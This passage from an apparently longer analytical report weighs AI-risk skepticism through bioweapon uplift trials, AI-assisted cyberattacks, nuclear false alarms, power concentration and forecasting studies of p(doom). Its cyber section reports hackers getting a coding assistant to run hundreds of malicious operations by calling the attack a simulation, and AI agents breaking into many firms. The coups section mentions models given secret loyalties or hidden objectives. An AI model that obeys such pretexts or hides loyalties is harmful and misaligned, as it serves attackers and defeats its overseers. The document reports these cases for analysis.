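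The models had often given the others wrong advice, and the 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. That weakens the skeptic's best result, because part of the barrier was that models from mid-2025 were unreliable. Only a new trial can show how much difference better advice makes, but the forecasters expect little. After seeing the results, they predicted that 7% of AI users would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

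A skeptic can also point out that the trial covered only part of what an attacker would have to do. Olvera notes in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that if a plan has seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the whole plan works less than 1% of the time. AI that makes one step certain raises this only to 1.6%. But if AI raised every step from 50% to 70%, the plan would work 8% of the time, about ten times as often as without AI. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether AI helps with the physical steps or only with the planning. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the evidence so far suggests that AI helps much more with digital work than with physical work.

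Novices may also be the wrong people to test. The review suggests that people with university training in biology may gain more from AI, because they can ask better questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for new kinds of trial to measure how much AI helps experts, and says nobody knows whether current trials overstate or understate the effect outside the laboratory. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard against them.

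In 2025, while the dispute continued, several AI companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a weapon. Safeguards are much rarer in specialised biology software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 such tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards.

### Cyberattacks

Language models are better suited to hacking than to laboratory work, because hacking happens entirely on a computer. In a DARPA competition, one AI system working alone found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had hidden in real software. Still, the Safety Report, which covers evidence up to late 2025, says nobody had reported a real attack that AI carried out alone from start to finish. The nearest case was an intrusion in which, by one developer's estimate, AI did 80% to 90% of the work and people made the critical decisions.

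Criminals have since handed over more of the work to AI. In August 2025 Semafor's *Hackers use Anthropic's AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt* (2025) reported that a hacker had used Claude Code to extort at least 17 companies. Reuters' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals … used SpaceX's Cursor AI tool* (2026) describes how a new ransomware gang broke into at least seven firms the next spring with the help of Cursor, a coding assistant. The gang had left a server open to the internet, so the security company Gambit could read 28 of its chats with the assistant. The hackers got Cursor to carry out hundreds of malicious operations by telling it that the attack was a simulation.

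That assistant ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than the best available. Gambit's head of threat intelligence guessed that it made the hackers 30% to 50% faster, which is useful to a gang but not transformative. Reuters could not establish how much the assistant had contributed to the break-ins.

The cases from autumn 2026 are harder to dismiss. Mehr News' *هوش مصنوعی یک تنه بیش از ۱۰۰ شرکت را هک کرد*, which relays a Reuters report, describes a criminal who left nearly everything to AI agents, which worked for hours at a time and broke into more than 100 companies. In November Google described attackers whose AI reads each new software update, works out which flaw the update fixes and builds an attack on that flaw before other companies have installed the update, all without human involvement. That month the FBI also warned about ARTEX, a free tool that lets people with minimal technical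 expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) covers both Google's findings and the FBI's warning.

Nicholas Butts, who directs AI and cybersecurity policy at Microsoft, gives the skeptic some support in NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. He says that attackers still get in mostly through flaws known for years, and that AI is not a better hacker than the best people. AI's advantage is speed and scale once attackers are inside. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. In May 2026 Google reported the first case it knew of in which criminals had used AI to find an unknown flaw for a mass attack, which was stopped before it began, according to Reuters' *Cybercriminals are innovating in AI-led hacking operations*.

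It is also unclear whether AI has made cyberattacks more frequent or more severe overall, since part of the recorded increase may come from better detection. The gang's known victims included a maker of cleaning products, a garage-door manufacturer and a title insurer. None of these cases comes close to an attack that shuts down power and water across a continent for months. Such an attack could kill a great many people, but it would still leave most of humanity alive. The skeptic's sixth link therefore holds up well against the claim that cyberattacks could cause extinction. The second link, that models are unreliable, is much less reassuring, because hackers have already profited from using unreliable models.

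### Military use and nuclear decisions

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (early 2026), Marcus wrote that exaggerated claims about AI had led governments to use "manifestly unreliable tech" in war, which could accidentally escalate a conflict and kill thousands or millions of people. He was reacting to a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or for drones that attack without a person's approval. According to Marcus, the Pentagon then signed a looser contract with OpenAI.

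This is Marcus's opinion, and he offers no estimate of how likely such an accident is. But the mechanism is easy to show with nuclear early warning. Let a be the chance of a real attack on a given day, d the chance that the system detects it, and f the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. When the alarm sounds, the probability that the attack is real is

P(attack given alarm) = d × a / (d × a + f × (1 − a))

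Suppose the system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm only once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. If the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million, only about 1% of alarms are genuine. Making false alarms ten times rarer raises that to only 9%. Operators could then work their whole careers without seeing a false alarm, and any alarm they did see would still probably be false.

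In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles and partly because he distrusted the new system. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the alarm. People tend to trust a computer's output without checking it enough, a habit called automation bias, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes early evidence that relying on AI encourages it. People might find a language model's fluent written assessment harder to doubt than a warning light.

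There is little direct evidence about how language models behave in a crisis. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play the leaders of eight imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, and a game with nothing at stake is a poor guide to what a general staff would do with a model's advice.

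A skeptic can answer that nobody plans to let a chatbot launch missiles. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Human control would prevent an AI system from launching them itself, but a president who relies on an AI system's summary could still act on a hallucination. A stronger answer is that nuclear war was possible long before AI, so AI is responsible only for the change in the risk. AI could reduce the risk if it helps analysts recognise false alarms. Nobody has measured the change, so its size is uncertain, but the lack of a measurement is only a weak reason to assume it is zero.

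### Losing influence gradually, or to a small group

People could also lose control of their future without a war or a rebellious machine. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies look after people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI takes over that work, they will depend on people less, and ordinary people may end up with no way to change course.

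Concentration of power in its full form requires AI that can replace most workers, so a late date for AGI reduces this danger. Some forms require much less capable AI. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, one for every 180 inhabitants, and could still read only a fraction of what people wrote. Current models can sort through everybody's messages. They would make many mistakes, but a government that wants to frighten its citizens can tolerate false accusations.

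Seizing power also normally takes the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. Tom Davidson, whose forecasting method gave AGI a 20% chance by 2100, co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which argues that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the soldiers' and officials' jobs. A small group might even build secret loyalty to itself into a model that a whole government later uses. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, according to the Safety Report, but nobody has established that such tampering would work in practice. Experts disagree about whether ordinary security measures would prevent it.

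Concentrated control of AI is the least tested of the four dangers. Elections, courts and competition between companies have limited the power of those who owned earlier technologies, and a skeptic can reasonably expect them to do so again. Yet even LeCun, who does not fear extinction, wrote in 2023 that control of AI by a small number of companies would be a catastrophe.

### Skeptics who take these dangers seriously

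Like LeCun, Marcus is a well-known skeptic who worries about dangers of this kind. In a January 2026 interview with Asia Business Daily, he said he did not expect AI to make humanity extinct, but he called it realistic that AI could seriously harm people through disinformation, bioterrorism or military miscalculation. He named cybercrime and fake pornography of real people as harms that were already occurring.

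Emily Bender focuses on what AI companies are doing now. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, a lecture at the University of Washington, Bender (2026) covers the taking of people's data as well as the harms to workers, privacy and the environment that she had criticised before. One of her examples is OpenAI's announcement that 260 physicians had helped to make ChatGPT Health. They did this by annotating 600,000 of the model's answers, about 2,300 each, and she thinks the company was borrowing their professional prestige. She also thinks chatbots are ruining the supply of information, because their answers cut readers off from the sources and from the chance to compare them. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued against such products in their 2025 book *The AI Con*.

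These harms have a probability of 100%, but p(doom) excludes them because none would count as an existential catastrophe, and Bender does not present them as one. Marcus adds that dramatic talk of extinction draws attention away from them. If he is right, people who quote a low p(doom) to show that AI is harmless repeat their opponents' mistake of treating extinction as the only question.

### What a narrow definition leaves out

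Some people count only human extinction as doom. Under that definition, a permanent dictatorship that runs on AI adds nothing to p(doom), however likely it is, and neither does a disaster that kills many people but not all.

Parry and colleagues asked a panel of forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the disappointing laboratory trial. When the forecasters imagined a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, the median rose to 0.7%.

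Suppose that such AI arrives, and that it adds the difference between 0.3% and 0.7% to the risk every year until 2100. Suppose also that an outbreak of this kind kills a million people on average, and that one in 100,000 of them would kill everybody. These last two figures are only for illustration. Then

expected outbreaks due to AI = 74 years × 0.4% ≈ 0.3

expected deaths ≈ 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 300,000

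P(extinction) ≈ 0.3 / 100,000 = 0.0003%

The chance of at least one such outbreak is about 26%. The chance of extinction is a thirtieth of LeCun's upper limit of 0.01%, so a skeptic could accept these numbers and still report a p(doom) of practically zero.

Extinction should have its own figure because it would also prevent all later generations from existing, which many philosophers think makes it far worse than its death toll. Disasters short of extinction need a separate figure. A health ministry deciding whether to pay for disease surveillance needs the 26% and the 300,000 deaths, and the skeptic's p(doom) provides neither.

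## Skeptics' published estimates of doom and their forecasting record

Few skeptics have put a number on the risk of an AI catastrophe. People usually quote the near-zero figures of Marc Andreessen, Yann LeCun and the software engineer Grady Booch. The founder of the speech-synthesis site 15.ai, who calls himself 15, has given a less well-known estimate but specified much more clearly what it covers.

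| Person | P(doom) | Date | Period | Reason or comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grady Booch | About 0% | December 2023 | None | As likely as all the oxygen in his room moving to one corner and suffocating him |
| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01% | April 2024 | None | Less likely than an asteroid wiping people out |
| Marc Andreessen | 0% | June 2024 | None | His 2023 essay argues that AI has no wants or goals |
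| 15 | Under 1% | September 2026 | Extinction by 2100 | People will always find ways to intervene |

Taken literally, Booch's comparison implies an extremely small probability of doom. A small room of 30 cubic metres contains about 1.6 × 10²⁶ oxygen molecules. The chance that all of them are in the same chosen half of the room at a given moment is ½ multiplied by itself that many times, a decimal that starts with about 5 × 10²⁵ zeros after the point. No argument about AI could support such precision, so Booch presumably meant that doom will not happen.

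LeCun's upper limit of 0.01% appeared in a TechRadar article about another researcher's warning. It fits poorly with his comparison, which rates AI as less dangerous than asteroids. Toby Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids and comets at about one in a million per century. If AI is less dangerous than that, LeCun's limit should be at least 100 times lower.

The best-known public list of p(doom) figures doesn't include Rodney Brooks, Robin Hanson or Gary Marcus, and none of the dated predictions Brooks tracks is about a catastrophe. The total skeptic therefore has to cite one group of people for late AI timelines and another for a near-zero probability of doom.

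The higher figures are just as hard to compare. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers ten years, while Roman Yampolskiy's of at least 99.9% covers a century. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, gave 50% assuming somebody builds superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave over 50% on his own judgement but 10% to 20% after allowing for other people's opinions.

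Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, explained his 20% estimate of doom in 2023. He saw a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity at scale. Multiplying these gives more than 25%, so he must have rounded down or allowed for something else.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two studies that gave all participants the same definitions and deadlines. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the tournament in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *#200*). Participants first made forecasts in private and then debated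 them online in teams. Team members voted on whose explanations had helped most, and the winners received cash prizes.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction (private forecasts) | 0.5% | 6% |
| AI causes human extinction (final forecasts) | 0.38% | 3% |
| Humanity goes extinct from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Some disaster kills at least 10% of people within five years | 9% | 20% |

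The experts in the first two rows are AI specialists, and those in the other rows come from all the fields. Over months of argument, the gap between the specialists' and superforecasters' estimates on AI fell from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6. The specialists' estimate was twelve times the superforecasters' at the start and still about eight times at the end. Karger isn't sure that persuasion caused even this change, because the specialists may have been reacting to news about growing interest in AI safety.

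Some of the debates stalled when an expert cited Ord's estimates and a superforecaster answered that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concluded that neither side had materially changed the other's views. It also found that strong believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts. A skeptic can reasonably suspect that people make extreme forecasts when nobody can check them for decades, but this is also a reason to distrust a forecast of 0%.

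### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together people who disagreed even more. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how they recruited 11 skeptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 experts who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other people in the effective altruism movement had recommended the worried experts. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

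An existential catastrophe meant extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. This definition excludes a permanent dictatorship and rule by machines over a large human population.

At the start, the median skeptic gave AI a 0.10% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried expert gave it 25%. After eight weeks, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Six of the worried experts had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the attention politicians and the public had paid to AI risk since GPT-4's release, not to anything the skeptics had said.

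Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The date of AGI doesn't explain it either. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about "powerful AI", meaning AI that beats people at the cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median skeptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, slightly more than the worried experts' 88%. If powerful AI is necessary for a catastrophe, then roughly

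skeptics: 0.12% / 90% ≈ 0.13%

worried experts: 20% / 88% ≈ 23%

These are the implied chances of catastrophe by 2100 if powerful AI arrives by then. They are approximate because they come from dividing one median by another, but they differ by a factor of about 170, almost the same as the original estimates. These skeptics reached a very low p(doom) without relying on the total skeptic's fourth link, that AGI is a century or more away.

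The skeptics expected AI to become dominant much later than the worried experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups when, if ever, AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future and have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The worried experts' median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Some skeptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that many odd tasks would still need people.

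The two groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. These included extinction, the loss of half the population because of misaligned AI, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that at least one of these would happen, and the worried experts gave 40%.

The longer period does not account for all of the increase from 0.12% to 30%. If the 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, the chance by 2100 would be

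1 − 0.7^(77/1000) ≈ 2.7%

This is more than 20 times the skeptics' estimate of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. The rest of the difference must come from the wider range of harms, or from an expectation that most of the danger lies after 2100. Quoting only the 0.12% figure therefore leaves out most of what the skeptics feared. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and many considered their own low estimates worrying.

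The skeptics based their estimates on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried experts started from the extinction of many large animals on most continents after people arrived, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Both starting points are defensible but hard to test.

The medians show that well-informed people can hold a very low estimate after hearing the other side at length, although the skeptics' 0.12% was still 12 times LeCun's upper limit. The study was small, and the institute chose people because they disagreed, so the medians do not show what superforecasters or experts in general believe.

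### Evidence that would change the skeptics' minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. According to Karger, the skeptics gave this about a 1% chance but said such a conclusion would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

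A person's estimates have to average out to the present one, so this also determines how far the opposite answer would lower the risk:

0.1% = 1% × 1% + 99% × r

r ≈ 0.09%

If no evaluator reaches that conclusion by 2030, the skeptics should barely change their minds. They could one day become ten times as worried, but they do not expect to. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

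The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are the kind of practical demonstration that the skeptics said they would find more convincing than theory. The break-ins did not settle this crux, because they did not show that an agent could copy itself, support itself and avoid shutdown. Other common points of debate, such as AI's effect on the economy over the next few years, mattered little to either group's estimate.

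For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. Another possible reason is that people's estimates of doom partly follow those of their friends and colleagues. Some critics of p(doom) say the number mainly signals membership in a group that takes AI risk seriously, and an estimate of 0% could signal group membership too.

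### One in 20 or one in 15 million

How a question is asked can change estimates of a small probability far more than eight weeks of debate did. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI.

The institute then gave the same group examples of unlikely events, such as dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) or a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time people answered by filling in the missing number in "1 in X". Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

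Since 5% is 1 in 20, the estimate for extinction fell by a factor of

15,000,000 / 20 = 750,000

The estimated chance of extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. With about 8.2 billion people alive, that lowers the expected deaths from about 164 million to about 270. A government that relied on the first survey would treat AI as an emergency, while one that relied on the second would be more concerned about ordinary hazards such as faulty ladders.

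The second survey changed both the format and the examples, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the "1 in X" format. The institute later removed the least likely events from its list, and several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They may not have understood the numbers, or they may have chosen the lowest option to mean "very unlikely".

Percentages can also overstate how likely someone thinks doom is. In everyday life, people mostly use them for things that happen fairly often, so someone who means "possible but very unlikely" may say 1% or 2%. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer that she was an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

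When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not tried the second version on superforecasters or experts. Both groups should be less sensitive to wording, because superforecasters work with probabilities all the time and many of the experts already had firm views. But a 750,000-fold effect could be a thousand times weaker and still exceed the gap between the skeptics and the worried experts in 2023.

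This weakens both sides' numbers. A worried person cannot treat the public's 2% as a considered judgement, and Booch's and LeCun's estimates came with the same sort of prompt as the second survey, a comparison with something extremely unlikely.

### Refusing to give a number

Narayanan and Kapoor would give no number, since nobody can calculate p(doom) reliably. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes the less drastic change of asking separately how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

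The two answers give a range. In the mathematics of evidence that CSET uses, Belief is the share of the evidence that supports a claim, and Plausibility is the share that does not count against it:

Belief(doom) ≤ P(doom) ≤ Plausibility(doom) = 1 − Belief(no doom)

Suppose an analyst thinks that 5% of the evidence points to catastrophe, 60% points to safety, and 35% favours neither. Her probability of catastrophe ranges from 5% to 40%. A colleague who assigns 5% to catastrophe and 94% to safety has a range of 5% to 6%. Both might answer "5%" if asked for their p(doom), although the analyst knows much less.

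The method makes near-zero estimates hard to justify. To say that p(doom) is under 0.01%, a skeptic needs enough evidence that AI is safe to bring Plausibility below 0.01%. Finding flaws in the arguments for doom lowers Belief but does not change Plausibility. Most of the skeptics' best arguments are of this kind, including Marcus's complaint that nobody has explained how a superintelligence would kill everyone.

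Karger replies to people who reject all such numbers that decisions already depend on unstated forecasts. An official who ignores AI risk is treating it as small, and writing down a figure lets other people challenge it. He recommends testing a policy against both of the tournament's estimates, roughly 0.3% and 3%. Officials don't have to decide which estimate is right if the policy makes sense at both, but they should be less sure of it if it makes sense at only one.

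This works well for precautions that impose little burden, such as rules for reporting accidents, which would be worth having at either estimate. It is much less useful for deciding whether to ban more powerful models. A ban would impose a heavy burden, so whether it is worthwhile might depend on the probability of doom, which nobody can establish.

### Whether talk of doom is marketing

Some skeptics think AI companies talk about doom because it helps sell AI. A machine that could end the world must be powerful, so warnings may impress customers and investors. They may also lead governments to write rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

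There is some support for the claim that AI companies warn of doom to attract investment. Dario Amodei gave a 10% to 25% chance that things go really badly, Sam Altman called the risk "big enough to take seriously", and both run companies that have raised enormous sums. Marcus blames warnings of doom for drawing investors to the leading developers. Neither point shows that the companies planned this, since people who sincerely fear a technology may also attract money by talking about it.

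The history does not fit the accusation well. The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is a programmer's comment on the rationalist forum LessWrong in 2009, six years before OpenAI was founded. The most extreme figures also come from people with no AI models to sell. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives more than 95%, and the physicist Max Tegmark more than 90%. Company leaders tend to give lower numbers. Skeptics can answer that a moderate figure is the best advertisement, because it makes the product sound important without suggesting that the company should close.

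Marketing less easily explains Coxon's September 2026 warning that AI could kill everybody, or Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for a superintelligence. A company trying to reassure its customers would be unlikely to choose either message.

Neither man's statement proves that the danger is real. Safety teams attract people who already worry about AI, so their members are not a fair sample of experts, and former employees may still hold shares. But both statements are good evidence that some of the fear inside the companies is sincere.

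Commercial interests can also favor low estimates. Andreessen's firm invests in AI and could lose money if governments restricted it, so an estimate of 0% suits him at least as well as 20% suits Amodei. Even if every AI company had exaggerated the risk, that would only be a reason to ignore the companies' estimates. The skeptical superforecasters, who were not selling AI, still gave estimates above 0%.

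### Forecasts of AI against the outcomes

By late 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* found that both groups had underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group assigned in 2022 to what later happened.

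| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Dividing the experts' probability for each outcome by the superforecasters' shows how strongly that outcome favours the experts. For the Olympiad result, the ratio is 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7 to 1. If the four outcomes were independent, their combined ratio would be about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so the combined evidence is much weaker than that.

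Forecasts of climate technology erred in the opposite direction, overestimating progress. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also predicted that machines would remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters predicted 320,000, but the machines removed 10,000.

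The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which helped their accuracy on AI and hurt it on climate technology. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither was more accurate than a simple rule predicting that nothing would change or one predicting that present trends would continue. Those rules benefited from the many questions about slow-moving trends and unlikely events that did not happen.

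Expecting the world to change slowly usually produces good forecasts, but it didn't for AI between 2022 and 2025. Skeptics who cite superforecasters' low estimates of doom are relying on people who gave AI about a 1 in 43 chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did.

### Brooks's predictions from 2018

Brooks has kept the most careful record of any well-known skeptic. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In January 2026, he judged that they had held up well and that he had been slightly too optimistic overall.

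Brooks's best predictions concern machines in the physical world. He said electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was under 8.5%. He also said that before 2028 no robot would help old people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing. In July 2026, he declared that prediction correct 18 months early because he had seen no reliable demonstration of even one such task. He had expected space companies to fly tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, but both companies in that business have paused their flights.

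Most of Brooks's predictions, however, take the form "no earlier than" a given date, so they can fail only if something happens before then. Someone who predicted "no earlier than 2028" for two inventions would be right about both if one arrived in 2028 and the other never arrived. Brooks's score is good evidence that he did not underestimate progress in these areas, but it is little evidence of whether his later dates are too late.

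The score also depends on how strictly Brooks reads his own predictions. He predicted that before 2032 no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that lets passengers freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points, even in a limited area. Waymo's passengers in San Francisco already choose where to get in and out. Brooks still counts the prediction as open because remote staff sometimes give the cars instructions. Someone who considers a taxi driverless when nobody is at the wheel would mark the prediction wrong.

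He grades himself more generously on language models. He had predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts the rise of language models in 2023 as a success, though he admits he had no idea they would be the big thing. He got the date right, but language models use deep learning, as his own account of how they work makes clear, so they are not the advance beyond it that he predicted.

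The robotics and AI entries in his table don't mention mathematics or programming, where AI has since advanced fastest. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent record on robots and cars and still have failed to foresee the main events of 2026. His predictions also stop at 2050, so they cannot test his date of 2300 for AGI.

### Failed predictions of fast progress

Optimists have also made many failed forecasts. In 2016, Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists. Reading scans is only part of their work, and Hinton mistook progress on that task for progress on the whole job.

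Brooks collects similar cases from companies that were raising money. According to a 2022 story, electric air taxis would bring in revenue within three years, but revenue from flights in 2025 was zero. One developer, Lilium, filed for bankruptcy twice in a few months. The head of a company that makes humanoid robots has predicted that they will be in 10% of US homes by 2030. According to Brooks, such companies' current plans for home robots all depend on a person controlling the robot remotely.

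But Brooks missed a case of fast growth. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later, an increase of about 38% a year. He says this surprised him, but it does not count against his score because he had written nothing specific about it.

Predictions of fast progress have generally done worst for machines that must work safely among people, while skeptical predictions have done worst for AI that works entirely on a computer. Todd's comparison of AI forecasts with recent progress is consistent with the point about skeptical predictions.

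### From short-term accuracy to 2100

Short-term accuracy gives little help in deciding whose estimates for 2100 to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute divided the tournament's participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and people who had forecast the past three years well were about as worried about AI as people who had forecast them badly.

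Karger had expected that people who disagree completely about 2100 could make similar forecasts for 2025, because a flat line and the beginning of an exponential curve look alike for a while. Rose Hadshar, who worked with the institute on a write-up of the tournament's AI forecasts, found limited evidence that superforecasters' skill extends to AI or to questions decades away.

A calculation shows how little the record could change even if it did carry over. Somebody who trusts both groups equally would average 0.38% and 3%, which gives a 1.7% chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. Suppose the Olympiad result shifts that trust by 3.7 to 1 towards the experts. Then

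P(extinction) = 0.79 × 3% + 0.21 × 0.38% ≈ 2.4%

Trusting only the experts would raise the estimate to just 3%, and trusting only the superforecasters would lower it to just 0.38%. The lack of correlation suggests that even the change from 1.7% to 2.4% is too large, because accuracy about a mathematics contest may be unrelated to accuracy about extinction.

More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A "yes" would count heavily against the superforecasters' timeline, but it would not settle whether AGI is dangerous, the question on which the skeptics and the worried experts of 2023 disagreed most.
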